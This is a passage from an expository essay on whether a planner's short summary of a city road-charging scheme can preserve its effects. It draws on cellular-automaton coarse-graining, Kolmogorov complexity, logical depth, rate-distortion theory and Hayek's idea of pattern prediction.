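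In these examples, discarding only irrelevant information leaves too much detail for a summary. For rule 110, the universal automaton, it removes one colour out of 64 with blocks of six, and with blocks of twelve it still leaves nearly 3,000 colours out of 4,096. The drastic simplifications, such as the one from rule 146 to rule 128, discard relevant information. A council that asks for two pages is asking for a summary that discards relevant information too, and such a summary can be correct about everything it reports and still leave out an effect that grows for years.

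### How much a reviewer gains

The figure of 240 out of 256 sounds like good news for the council, but much of it comes from coarse-grainings that nobody would want. Rule 110 is the clearest case. Israeli and Goldenfeld offered it as proof that an irreducible system can be predictable at a coarse level. (They counted universality as enough for irreducibility. Under the formal definition, rule 110 is only a candidate.)

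Rule 110 can never produce the five cells 01010, so that string appears only in a starting row. A coarse description can mark each block of five cells as 1 if it is 01010 and as 0 otherwise. After one coarse step, every block is 0 and stays 0. This is rule 0, which turns every cell white, and it meets the condition exactly. The forecast is always right, but it is the same whatever rule 110 is computing. Telling the council that no car will be in two places at once would be similarly uninformative. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call the result trivial.

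Thirty-two of Song and Grochow's 56 new reductions are of this type and end in a rule that makes every cell white or every cell black. Another 12 end in rule 204, which leaves every cell unchanged.

Even the empty kind of reduction is impossible for rule 30. Each new cell is the exclusive-or of its left neighbour with something that depends only on the other two cells. Given any row, one can therefore choose the two rightmost cells of the previous row freely and work out the rest from right to left. This means every block, of any size, has a possible past, whereas the empty reduction needs a block that has none. The same argument, or its mirror image, covers rules 45, 106 and 154.

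The reduction of rule 146 is more informative, but only briefly if the starting row is random. A block is black after 12 steps only if 27 particular cells were all black at the start, which has a probability of about one in 134 million. The coarse picture therefore turns white almost at once, while the cells continue to form complicated patterns.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also built an irreducible automaton that reduces to something less trivial. Each cell carries a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110, which is hard to predict, and the digits follow rule 128, which is easy. The projection keeps only the digits, and it works because the letters and digits never affect each other.

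The condition does not require that the result interest anyone. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), collapsing every state of a system into one satisfies consistency requirements of this kind, and Israeli and Goldenfeld had to exclude that projection separately. Physicists usually begin with a quantity they want, such as an average, and ask whether it obeys a law. Israeli and Goldenfeld instead used whichever projection met the condition. On their account, the system determines which projections are valid, and people can choose only among those. The council already has its question, about the cleaners' bus, and there may be no valid projection that answers it.

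A rougher description sometimes follows a rule of its own. Rule 184 is a model of single-lane traffic in which a black cell is a car, and each car moves one place to the right if that place is empty. If we group the cells into blocks of two and record only whether each block holds zero, one or two cars, these three states follow their own rule. They distinguish empty road, flowing traffic and jams, which is roughly the information a traffic department would want. In blocks of four, the number of cars alone no longer determines what happens next, so Israeli and Goldenfeld's projection needs six states rather than the five that would record zero to four cars.

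A projection is also much easier to check than to find. Checking one for blocks of seven means going through about two million cases, which a laptop can do quickly, but finding one by trying every possibility is infeasible. The council could therefore test a simplified model of this exact kind if a planner offered one. If the planner reported that no such model existed, the council couldn't confirm this, and on present knowledge the planner couldn't prove it either.

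### Weak emergence

A large-scale fact can be stated briefly even when no large-scale rule exists for deriving it. The philosopher Mark Bedau called a property of a whole system *weakly emergent* if it follows entirely from the parts and their interactions, but people can derive it only by simulating them.

*Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) gives the example of Langton's ant, which walks on a grid of black and white squares. The ant turns left on a white square and right on a black one, then changes the square's colour and moves one square forward. Its path looks random for about 10,000 steps. Then it falls into a pattern of 104 steps that repeats forever and carries it away in a straight line. Nobody knows how to deduce this from the rule without simulating the ant.

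"The ant wanders for 10,000 steps and then leaves in a straight line" is a good one-line summary of the ant, but there is no simpler ant that a person could run instead. In the same way, the planner might learn by simulation that the road charges will work for three years and then push most of the traffic onto the ring road. The council could easily read that sentence, but could not have reached it by reasoning about averages. So weak emergence supports the claim that some plans have no shortcut, even for predicting their broad effects, but not the further claim that those effects have no short description.

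*On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) makes the stronger claim that for many cellular automata, no procedure can compute the large-scale properties and long-term behaviour from the rule for the cells. Like other undecidability results, this does not rule out forecasts over a fixed period.

### What a gas has

A gas is the standard example of a simple whole with complicated parts. Sornette and Osorio (2010) discuss it in *Prediction* alongside Israeli and Goldenfeld's automata. Each cubic metre of office air contains more than 10^25 molecules, and each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The air as a whole still obeys pV = nRT, where p is its pressure, V its volume, T its temperature, n the amount of gas and R a constant.

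The comparison with gases makes the automata results look stronger than they are. People could measure pressure and volume, and wanted to know them, long before anyone had a theory of molecules. The gas law also holds for nearly every arrangement the molecules might be in. The projection that makes rule 146 predictable came from a search through every possibility, and its main prediction is that solid black stretches disappear.

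A recent theory explains part of the difference by symmetry. In *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, Rosas (2025) studies systems with an element of chance. He proves that if swapping some of the parts leaves a system's behaviour unchanged, and the coarse description ignores exactly those swaps, then knowing every detail gives no better forecast of the coarse future than knowing only the coarse past. This can also hold without such symmetry.

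His example is a simple model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, with probability q, one molecule chosen at random moves to the other chamber. If k of the n molecules are on the left, the chance that the left side loses one is qk/n, and the chance that it gains one is q(n − k)/n. Because the molecules are interchangeable, both chances depend only on k for fixed n and q. The probabilities for the next count can therefore be calculated from the current count without tracking individual molecules.

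Tracking only the count takes far less computation than tracking every possible arrangement of the molecules. Suppose an observer gets noisy readings of each molecule's position and keeps a probability for every arrangement. Rosas calculates that one update would take a supercomputer about fourteen days for 40 molecules and about forty thousand years for 50. Tracking only the count takes a few millionths of a billionth of a second. However, the observer loses some information about the count by using only the total of the readings.

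In a second test, Rosas simulated a network of 400 artificial neurons that stores the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Coarse descriptions that respected those symmetries predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random descriptions of the same size.

Residents are not interchangeable the way molecules are, because tomorrow's traffic changes if a night-shift cleaner and an office worker swap homes. Rosas's theory allows partial symmetry, in which parts are interchangeable only within their own group. Each way of grouping them gives another self-contained level. A council might get a similar level if its modellers counted people by district, working hours and income, and if people within each group behaved alike. The cleaners would then appear in the result only if the modellers had made them a group.

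A plan changes the system it acts on, which makes its consequences harder to predict than the behavior of a gas that is only observed. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, compare self-contained levels to software. When a program computes c = a + b, the result depends on a and b, not on the electrons in the chip. They distinguish *informational closure*, in which the finer details don't help to predict the coarse level, from *causal closure*, in which setting the coarse variables guarantees the coarse outcome. According to a survey, *Emergence* (2025), they showed that the two are equivalent. But Rosas and colleagues caution that their method guarantees what would happen under a change only if the observer sees the whole system or the probabilities stay the same when someone intervenes. A coarse traffic model that has fitted twenty years of data without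 road charges may meet neither condition when charges begin.

Israeli and Goldenfeld required an exact match for every starting row, partly because there is no natural notion of a small error in an automaton. A council can tolerate small errors. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) uses a looser standard, which is whether a few coarse quantities are adequate within a stated tolerance. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) uses the term "macroscopic closure error" for the difference between the result of simplifying after the run and the result of simplifying before it. Even rule 30 is partly predictable under a looser standard. About half the cells in its centre column will be black, judging by the first billion, though no known coarse-graining yields that figure.

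All of these theories assume that someone has already settled which coarse quantities to track. Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, constructs a system with a complete list of candidate quantities. For any particular time, a computer can work out which of them a forecast needs. But no procedure can determine, for every quantity on the list, whether a forecast will ever need it, because that would amount to deciding whether an arbitrary program eventually stops. The proof requires an infinite system. In a finite one, an exhaustive search would settle the question, though it might take too long to be practical. The council faces a practical version of this problem, since the figure that matters in eight years may be one that nobody thought to include in the two pages.

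## How short a faithful summary can be

The road-charge argument goes from the claim that nobody can find the city's future by a shortcut to the claim that no short description preserves the plan's effects. The first claim is about the work of computing the future, and the second is about the length of a description. Computer science measures work and length separately, and one can be large when the other is small. For example, there is no known shortcut for computing the rows of rule 30, yet each row has a very short description.

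### Rules, starting states and step numbers

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of 2,000 digits that repeats "01" has low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, since a fixed-length translator can turn programs in one language into programs in the other. There are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits, and Zwirn and Delahaye use this to derive a limit on compression. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

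The rows of rule 30 are among the exceptions. When the automaton starts from a single black cell, row 1,000,000 is 2,000,001 cells wide. A complete description needs only the rule (eight binary digits), the starting cell, the step number (20 binary digits) and a few lines of code for running automata. Computing the row from that description by direct simulation takes about a trillion cell updates. For row one trillion, the step number has 40 binary digits and the simulation takes about 10^24 updates. A machine that made a trillion updates a second would need about 32,000 years.

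In any system with exact rules and no chance events, the starting state, the rules and the elapsed time completely describe the present state. Only the elapsed time changes as the system runs, and writing it down takes one more binary digit each time the number of steps doubles. So running the system longer can add an enormous amount of computation while adding almost nothing to the length of the description.

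Probably no short description preserves every detail of a city's future. The starting state includes the homes, jobs and habits of a million people, and every later accident, illness or whim adds a fact that nobody can derive from something shorter. A full record would be long even if a simple formula governed the city's traffic, so irreducibility is not the reason. Charles Bennett makes a similar point about genomes in *Complexity in the Universe*. A sizable part of a genome's information records what he calls "frozen accidents", evolutionary choices that could just as well have gone another way.

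### Logical depth

A defender of the argument could reply that a council can't use a summary that gives only a rule and a step number. "Run the city model for ten years with these 384,000 prices" completely describes the outcome for anyone who has the model and its data, but a councillor couldn't learn the plan's consequences by reading it. A summary of consequences has to be short, and its reader has to be able to work out the consequences quickly.

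Bennett's *logical depth* (1988) is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) relates Kolmogorov complexity to the length of the compressed object and logical depth to the time it takes to decompress it.

Bennett needed a more careful definition of depth, as *Kolmogorov Last Discovery* (2023) recounts. The shortest program for an object may be only a few bits shorter than a far faster one, such as a program that just prints the object, and an object like that should not count as deep. He therefore considered defining an object's depth at significance level s as the least time in which any program at most s bits longer than the shortest one can produce it, a definition he later refined. When s is large, an object is deep if every fast program for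 it is much longer than the shortest one.

A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. A record of a million coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program is about as long as the record and just prints it. Bennett's candidate for a deep string is the second million digits of π. They look random, and no known program for them is both small and fast, but a small program can produce them slowly by computing π and discarding the first million digits. He adds that nobody has proved these digits deep. Grassberger's *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) gives the centre column of rule 86, the mirror image of rule 30, as another presumably deep sequence, since its description is tiny and nobody knows a shortcut for computing it.

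The argument's step from work to length is sound for a deep object if the reviewer wants the whole object. If row one trillion of rule 30 is as deep as it seems, anyone who wants every cell must either receive about two trillion cells or do the work of computing them. This is the best case for premise 2.

Irreducibility does not guarantee depth, however. Zwirn and Delahaye treat irreducibility as a property of how successive states are related, and an irreducible process can pass through states that are simple to describe and quick to produce. A planner would also find it hard to show that a particular outcome has no short description. Grassberger points out that nobody can be sure of having found the shortest program for a string, because a shorter one might take arbitrarily long to run. Trying programs therefore gives only an upper limit on the string's complexity.

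### Answers that fit in one bit

If someone asks only whether the centre cell of row one trillion is black, the answer is one bit, regardless of the length of the row or the 10^24 updates.

Bennett gives a more striking example, using a box designed by Moore in which a single moving particle can carry out any computation, given the right starting position. One starting position sends the particle into a marked region of the box if and only if White has a winning strategy in chess. Nobody knows whether White has one, and finding out by brute force is infeasible, but the answer could be reported in one word, "yes" or "no".

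So premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. The council may have no good reason to believe a short answer, but that would be because the answer is hard to check, not because it is short.

A council will have more than one question, but the answers to a modest list of questions still fit easily on two pages. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possible futures. Premise 2 can be true only if the council needs a very large number of answers and no shorter message conveys them well enough. Whether a shorter message is good enough depends on how many mistakes the council can accept, and information theory describes this trade-off between length and accuracy exactly.

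### Shorter lists with mistakes in them

Claude Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, considered a source that produces a sequence of letters and a receiver who may get some of them wrong. He drew up a table of costs, with an entry for each way of mistaking one letter for another. This table is the *distortion measure*, the rule for how bad each error in a description is. The *rate-distortion function*, R(D), is the fewest bits per letter that keep the average cost at or below D. In symbols,

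R(D) = min I(X; Y),

where X is the true letter and Y is the letter the receiver ends up with. The minimum is over every way of producing Y from X that keeps the average cost within D. The quantity I(X; Y), the mutual information, is the average number of bits that Y gives about X.

For a source with two equally likely letters, and a cost of 1 for each mistake, the formula becomes

R(D) = 1 − H(D), where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D),

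for D up to one half. H is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, and it measures how uncertain the outcome is. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose the road charges cover a larger region with a million households, and each household independently has a 50% chance of ending up worse off. An exact list of who is worse off takes 1,000,000 bits. If the council allows 11% of the entries to be wrong, the list takes about 500,000 bits, because H(0.11) is very nearly one half.

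The summary can be shorter than the full list because one list can stand in for many similar ones. Suppose the planner and the council share a catalogue of lists. The planner finds one that differs from the true list in at most 110,000 places and sends only its catalogue number. There are 2^1,000,000 possible true lists, and each list in the catalogue can stand in for about 2^500,000 of them. The catalogue therefore needs at least about 2^500,000 lists, so a catalogue number takes about 500,000 bits. Shannon proved that for long sequences a catalogue not much larger than this minimum is enough. A cruder method is to report 780,000 households exactly and let the reader toss a coin for each of the other 220,000. About half of the tosses would be wrong, so this method uses 780,000 bits for about the same 11% error rate.

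| Entries the council accepts as wrong | Fewest bits for a million households |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 919,000 |
| 5% | 714,000 |
| 11% | 500,000 |
| 25% | 189,000 |
| 40% | 29,000 |
| 50% (a coin toss for each) | 0 |

Two pages of text hold about 6,000 characters, or 48,000 bits at eight bits per character. Even with an ideal catalogue, a message that long would leave about 37% of the list's entries wrong. Nobody could build or search a catalogue of the necessary size, so real summaries would do worse. This is a good argument that two pages are too short for a reviewer who needs to know which households are worse off.

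Recording whether each of the million households is worse off takes a million bits, but recording how many are worse off takes only 20, because the count is a whole number between zero and a million. The households, the plan, the future and the work of the simulation are the same in both cases. The second summary is shorter because the council now treats only a wrong total as an error, and no longer needs to know which households are worse off.

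### The cost of a wrong decision

Shannon left open what the distortions in the table measure, so they could measure how much worse the summary makes the council's decision. If the council is choosing between road charges and a tram line, and each is equally likely beforehand to be the better option, one bit identifying the better one reduces the distortion to zero. The number of bits grows slowly with the number of options, and identifying the best of a thousand plans takes ten.

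Several papers use this kind of loss in *bandit problems*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards it doesn't know. The loss from a choice is its *regret*, the reward the learner gives up by not choosing the best option. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) defines a rate-distortion function with regret as the distortion. If A is the best option and B is the option the learner settles for, R(D) is the smallest mutual information I(B; A) for which the expected regret is at most D.

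*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) interprets such a function as the least new information a decision-maker must gather to make a satisfactory decision. This amount can be small even when identifying the very best option would take infinitely many bits. For example, the best toll for a bridge might be any amount between 0 and 16 dollars, to any number of decimal places. If a toll within 50 cents of the best one is good enough, the planner only needs to know which of sixteen one-dollar bands contains the best toll, which takes four bits.

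*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) studies the setting closest to that of a planner and a reviewer. An observer sees the changing state of the world and sends a signal to a decision-maker, who then acts. To always take the best action, the decision-maker needs a signal that carries at least as many bits per step as the entropy rate of the best action, which measures how unpredictably that action changes. If the decision-maker accepts some regret, fewer bits are enough.

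The required signal therefore depends on how often the best decision changes, which may be far less often than the world does. Suppose a city reviews each day whether to keep its charges on, and the better choice changes at random, on average one day in 365. By the entropy formula, perfect daily advice takes about ten bits a year, even if the traffic differs every day.

*Deciding What to Learn* (2021) and *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) apply the same trade-off to choosing what is worth learning. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) also considers the reverse problem, finding the smallest expected loss possible under a limit on information. A council that will read only two pages faces this reverse problem. It could ask how much worse its decisions will be, on average, than they would be with unlimited reading.

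These are mathematical results about idealized learners, so they don't show how well people decide from summaries. *Deciding What to Learn* also leaves out delayed consequences, which are most of what a council worries about with road charges.

Counting bits this way judges a summary only by the decision it leads to, so the shortest adequate summary is the decision itself. A planner that sends "approve" meets this standard if approval is the better choice, but it gives the council nothing to think about. The planner must weigh a cleaner's lost hour against an office worker's saved six minutes as the council would, and the council may never have worked out how it would do that. The council can rely on the one-bit summary only if the planner is honest and is right about both the effects and the council's values. A longer summary gives the council a chance to notice when one of these conditions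 fails.

### Questions that come after the summary

No one can write the shortest faithful summary until someone has chosen a distortion measure, which sets how much each error or omission matters. But councillors often discover what they care about only when they see what a plan does. For example, they may not think to ask which households will lose time until they read that ten thousand will lose an hour a day.

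If the planner is still available and has kept its results, it can answer a yes-or-no follow-up question with one bit. A summary that prepares for every such question in advance must be much longer. Suppose the summary must allow the council to find out later, for any household it chooses, whether that household is worse off. The council could then ask about all million households and write down the exact list, so in the earlier example of even odds the summary must contain 1,000,000 bits. Even if the answer about each household may be wrong 11% of the time, the council could reconstruct a list with 11% of its entries wrong, which still takes about 500,000 bits.

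The argument's second premise is fairly strong for a written summary that has to serve questions nobody has thought of yet, but weak if the council can keep asking questions. The council therefore has a practical reason to demand access to the planner's detailed results, as well as the two-page summary, before it votes, though someone must still think of the right question to ask.

Grassberger holds that the observer determines which details are meaningful, and that no purely objective measure of complexity is possible. His example is the environmental disturbance that led to the extinction of the dinosaurs. An outside observer would see it as a large random fluctuation and could treat it as noise when describing life on Earth, but it was crucial to humans because they would not exist without it.

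### Probabilities that nobody knows

Rate-distortion theory starts from known probabilities. *On Communication of Analog Data From a Bounded Source Space* describes the classical version of the problem, in which successive outputs of the source are independent and follow the same probability distribution. It makes sense to judge a message by its average error under those conditions, but they don't hold for a region that introduces road charges, because the region has only one future and outcomes for its households are not independent.

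Households' outcomes are not independent, which allows a shorter summary. If all hundred households on a street end up better or worse off together, a million households amount to 10,000 streets, and the exact list takes 10,000 bits instead of a million. The figures in the table above are therefore pessimistic for households at even odds.

Wrong probabilities are more troublesome, especially for summaries that allow errors. Suppose the planner designs an exact code assuming that 1% of households will be worse off, but the true figure is 10%. The list will take about 677,000 bits, compared with 469,000 for a code designed for the true figure, though every entry will still be correct.

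Now suppose the council accepts errors in 1% of the entries, and the planner again expects 1% of households to be worse off. The planner can then meet the standard without sending anything, because the council can assume that nobody will be worse off. If 10% are actually worse off, 100,000 entries will be wrong, ten times the agreed limit, and the council can't tell this from the lack of a message.

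Kolmogorov complexity needs no probabilities, because it concerns a single object. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, discuss how far Kolmogorov's theory shares a purpose with Shannon's and where the two differ. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but ordinary compression programs come fairly close to a practical substitute. Grassberger describes the method of Ziv and Lempel, which splits a sequence into words, each made of an earlier word plus one new digit, and so adapts to the regularities as it goes. With such a method, the planner could compress an exact list efficiently without knowing the probabilities in advance, but it would not help the council decide which errors it can accept.

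### The one-in-a-thousand disaster

Shannon's standard is an average, which can stay small even when a summary leaves out what the council most needed to know, as the formula for yes-or-no outcomes shows. If the rarer outcome has probability p, then R(D) = H(p) − H(D) for D below p, and R(D) = 0 for D at or above p. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026), a tutorial, explains that R(D) reaches zero because a reader who always assumes the likelier outcome is wrong only as often as the rarer one occurs.

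Suppose one plan in a thousand ends in disaster. Summaries that never mention disasters are right about 999 of every 1,000 plans. If the council tolerates one error in a thousand, these summaries meet its standard and use no bits to describe disasters, even though the planner has simulated every plan and knows which one ends in disaster.

A summary can leave out a rare disaster even when the disaster's cost is counted. Suppose one plan in 1,000 leads to a disaster that costs 800 million dollars, and the other 999 lose nothing. Leaving the disaster out costs an average of 800,000 dollars per plan, so a council that accepts an average loss of a million dollars per plan would get no warning.

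Lack of space doesn't explain the missing warning either. H(0.001) is about 0.0114 bits per plan, so correctly reporting which of a thousand plans end in disaster would take about 11 bits in total. An average-error standard doesn't require even those 11 bits.

The same thing happens when the summary covers people instead of plans. If 1% of a million households end up worse off, an exact list of them takes about 81,000 bits. A readable list of the ten thousand addresses would run to about a hundred pages. If the council allows 1% of the entries to be wrong, an empty list is acceptable, and so is the statement "nobody will be worse off." For a decision like Wolfram's, which is bad for 1% of people, a summary can leave out all of those people and still count as good by the usual measure.

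A council could limit the worst error rather than the average one. For yes-or-no entries, that means no entry can be wrong, so in the region with even odds the list again needs a million bits.

Shannon's theory lets the council penalize the two kinds of mistake differently, so a better option is to forbid missed disasters and tolerate some false alarms. Suppose the council has a list of 1,000 equally likely disasters, exactly one of which will happen. The planner can name that one in 10 bits, or name a group of ten that includes it in fewer than 7 bits, with nine false alarms. Either message fits on one line of the two pages, but both work only for disasters that someone listed beforehand.

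## Hayek on predicting patterns instead of events

The calculations of summary length assumed that the planner knows which households will end up worse off. The economist Friedrich Hayek doubted that anyone could know such things about a society, however powerful their computer. He developed this position in the essays *Degrees of Explanation* (1955) and *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), and restated it for a wider audience in his Nobel lecture.

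In *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) blamed his fellow economists for the inflation of the time. Most had urged governments to keep total spending high, on the theory that employment rises with total demand. Hayek thought this theory was false and looked scientific mainly because total demand and employment can be measured. He attributed unemployment to a mismatch between what people want to buy and where workers are employed. Nobody could measure the wages and prices that would correct the mismatch, so he gave no figures. He preferred "true but imperfect knowledge" to a pretence of exactness. Economists still argue about his account of unemployment, but his argument about prediction doesn't depend on it.

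### How Hayek measured complexity

Hayek judged the complexity of a phenomenon by the smallest number of distinct variables a model needs to reproduce its characteristic pattern, not by the number of parts. The gas law, for example, needs only four variables, however many molecules the gas has. By this measure, living things are more complex than most of what physicists study, and societies are more complex still.

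Describing a society takes many variables because its parts are connected in particular ways. Hayek borrowed a distinction from Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation. To describe *unorganized* complexity, such as that of a gas, we only need to know how often each property occurs among the parts. To describe *organized* complexity, we also need to know which parts are connected to which. Two cities could have the same number of cleaners, buses and night shifts, but the road charges might strand cleaners only in the city where they all depend on a single route. Statistics that treat residents as unconnected individuals would show no difference between the two cities.

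Fiori (2009), in *Hayek's Theory on Complexity and Knowledge*, objects that Hayek gives the number of variables priority over the connections between them, although the connections explain how an order arises. Fiori adds that even very elementary structures can have many variables. Conversely, Rule 30 needs very few variables and still has no known shortcut, so the number of variables isn't a reliable guide to how much work it takes to run a model.

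### Formulas with the numbers missing

A formula with letters describes a whole class of cases, and replacing the letters with numbers picks out one of them. Suppose the number of cars that cross a bridge each day is a − b × (toll in dollars), where a and b are positive numbers that nobody has measured. The formula still predicts that a higher toll will mean fewer cars. If a is 10,000 and b is 1,000, it also predicts that raising the toll from 2 to 4 dollars will cut daily traffic from 8,000 cars to 6,000.

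Hayek used the term *pattern prediction* for a forecast of the kind of order that will appear, but not of the particular events. Similarly, an *explanation of the principle* shows how a kind of phenomenon comes about without explaining each instance. His best example was Darwin's theory of natural selection, which describes a general pattern whose details nobody can fill in.

Physical scientists also predict patterns. A mineralogist who says that the crystals of a certain mineral are hexagonal has predicted something about every crystal without describing any one of them. Hayek thought that people in physics generally assume they could add the missing detail if they wanted it, but that in economics the formula with its blanks may be the final result. Economists have equations that relate the prices and quantities of all goods, and anyone who could fill in every blank could calculate every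 price. But Vilfredo Pareto, one of the founders of this approach, called it "absurd" to suppose that anyone could collect all the data. Hayek traced the point back to sixteenth-century Spanish scholars, who held that only God could know the exact price.

The Nobel lecture illustrates this with a ball game between a few players of about equal skill. If we knew each player's state of attention and the condition of their heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, we could probably predict the result. We can't find out those facts, so we can't predict the result scientifically, even if we know perfectly well what effect each would have. We can still make some predictions, because anyone who knows the rules of different games can soon tell which one the players are playing, and which kinds of action to expect and which not.

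### Testing a pattern prediction

Hayek insisted that pattern predictions are scientific because they rule out some outcomes, and an observer may see one of those outcomes occur. A spectator who predicts that the players in a football match won't start carrying the ball in their hands could be proved wrong in one afternoon. Hayek's own example from economics was that a general rise in wages, with the money supply held constant, leads to unemployment. If wages rose under those conditions and unemployment did not, the theory would be wrong.

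In a passage from the 1955 essay, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 2174* (2017), Hayek compares stating the exact second at which the moon will be full tomorrow with stating only that it won't be full tomorrow. He considers the difference one of degree, since both statements rule something out, though people tend to count only the first as a real prediction. A vague or negative prediction can also matter more than a precise one. If there is no water on a certain journey, that is the most important thing for a traveller to know about it.

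The philosopher Scott Scheall (2015) turns this idea into a scale in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, giving each prediction a degree between 0 and 1 according to how much it rules out. A prediction of degree 1 excludes every possible event but one, and a statement of degree 0 excludes nothing. A complete theory with no data gives a pattern prediction, which falls somewhere in between. The degree rises toward 1 as the scientist fills in missing values or narrows their possible ranges. So a council with some of the facts about its city can make a narrower forecast than a bare pattern, and can narrow it further as it learns more, though some facts will help more than others.

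Refutation is seldom conclusive, however. In the bridge example, a rise in traffic after a rise in the toll would seem to refute the formula, but someone could always reply that something else had changed. As Scheall notes, philosophers of science have long recognized that a determined defender can protect any general claim in this way. The council should therefore ask the planner to say before the vote which observations would count against its prediction.

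### Missing facts and unfinished computations

Hayek and Wolfram both set limits on prediction, but for different reasons. For Hayek, the obstacle is gathering the facts. He said in his Nobel lecture that once someone had found out all the particular facts, it "should be easy enough" for modern computers to derive the prediction. Wolfram argues that the work of computing the result can remain even when all the facts are known.

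Hayek's limit, which comes from missing facts, and computational irreducibility can each occur without the other. Rule 90 has a shortcut, and at some steps a cell's colour depends on just two cells of the starting row. But if nobody has recorded one of those two cells, and it is equally likely to be black or white, a forecast will be right only half the time, and no computer can improve it. Rule 30 started from a single black cell is the opposite case, because all the facts are known and the only difficulty is computing the result.

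| | Hayek's limit | Wolfram's limit |
|---|---|---|
| What is lacking | Particular facts | Computing steps |
| Would a faster computer help? | No | Yes, though the number of steps stays the same |
| Would a better survey help? | Yes, as far as people can collect the facts | No |
| Clearest example | The ball game | Rule 30 from one black cell |

Hayek's limit doesn't depend on chaos either, and would hold even if small errors never grew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* does describe the social system he had in mind as "technically chaotic", so that even experts can only guess next week's stock prices, and that may be true of stock prices.

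Hayek's remark about computers is too optimistic as a general statement, and he offered no calculation to support it. It may hold for equations that need solving only once, but a model in which a million drivers react to each other day after day could take a long time to run even if we knew every value in it.

### A pattern prediction for the road charges

Under Hayek's approach, the council's two pages would look different. The figures of six minutes, 90 million dollars and a tenth more bus passengers would go, unless the planner could show how it had ascertained the facts behind them. In their place the council might read something like this:

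*Where a charge rises sharply from one quarter of an hour to the next, some drivers will set off earlier to avoid it. Some traffic will move from the charged roads to free side streets beside them. People who can choose their working hours will avoid more of the charges than people who can't. Where a bus is already nearly full, new passengers will crowd out some of the old ones.*

The prediction rules out several outcomes, so it can be tested. If traffic counts over the following year showed no bunching before any of the price rises and no extra cars on any side street next to a charged road, that would be strong evidence against the planner's account of how drivers behave. The council could arrange those counts cheaply.

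It also leaves out most of what the council wanted to know. It gives no average journey time or revenue figure, so the council can't use it to judge whether the scheme will pay for its cameras. It doesn't identify which side streets will fill up or which buses will become too crowded. The hospital cleaners from the earlier example appear only as a type, people with fixed hours who depend on a nearly full bus.

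Knowing the type still helps the council decide which facts to collect. A clerk can list the night buses that already run nearly full and ask the hospital about its shifts. If someone has thought of the pattern that puts the cleaners at risk, the council can find them without the planner forecasting in detail what will happen to them.

Hayek therefore wanted governments to work less like craftsmen, who shape their material directly, and more like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth. The council could do this by replacing the 384,000 fixed prices with a rule that raises the charge on any stretch of road until traffic there moves at a chosen speed. It could then reasonably predict the speed, within limits, but it would no longer know the prices in advance, and drivers who need to know tomorrow's charge might object. Hayek made a similar point about markets, where an economist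 can state the conditions for supply to match demand but never the particular prices at which it will.

### When the theory is incomplete too

Hayek usually wrote as if the scientist had an adequate theory and lacked only data. Scheall argues that Hayek's method implies another difficulty, which Scheall calls the *theory problem*. The theory may be missing parts, so even complete data would not yield a full prediction.

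Suppose there is another bridge near the toll bridge, and every dollar on its toll sends 600 more cars a day to the first one. The planner's formula has no term for the other bridge. If the first toll rises by one dollar and the other by two, the first bridge loses 1,000 cars a day and gains 1,200, so its traffic rises by 200 although the formula predicted a fall. Better measurements of a and b would not have prevented the mistake. Scheall calls the forecasts of such a theory *partial* pattern predictions, because they lack part of the pattern.

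Our knowledge of social questions is likely to have missing parts. Hayek wrote that knowing only one discipline is hardly ever enough to deal adequately with an event in society. Scheall adds that some relevant influences may belong to no existing discipline, and perhaps nobody can discover them. An AI planner that had absorbed the literature of every field would have an advantage over a committee of specialists in combining disciplines, but not in accounting for influences that none of them covers.

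The theory also has to specify how much conditions can change before the pattern breaks down. A model of bus crowding may work well until the bus company goes bankrupt or the hospital moves. Hayek's method allows for feedback between an order and the parts it arises from, and a complete theory would have to describe that feedback too.

Scheall regards this stricter limit on prediction as an implication of Hayek's own writings, not a refutation of them. It affects how the council can choose between forecasts. If one planner has a broad theory with little data and another has a narrow theory with all the data it needs, Scheall argues that no general principle can settle which of their predictions rules out more. The council would have to examine the two theories and their data in detail, or compare the planners' past records.

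### Too loose to choose between plans?

In *Hypothetical Pattern Explanations in Economic Science*, the philosopher of economics Wade Hands (2018) defends pattern predictions by asking what people use them for, and connects Hayek's view to recent work on models in biology. Biologists use the Hawk-Dove game to show how natural selection can favour animals that hold back in fights over food or territory. The model ignores differences in strength and much else, so it doesn't explain any actual fight. Its purpose is to explain why restraint is so common across many species.

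Hands makes the same case for a textbook model in economics, in which new firms enter a competitive market, supply increases and the price falls. Almost every assumption in the model is false of any real industry. Someone who wants to know why one firm cut its price last March would do better to find out who made the decision and why. Yet economists have relied on the model since Adam Smith, and Hands infers from its wide use among businesses that it tracks the broad pattern reliably. This inference is fairly weak, since people can keep using a poor model for a long time, as Hayek complained they did with the employment theory of his day.

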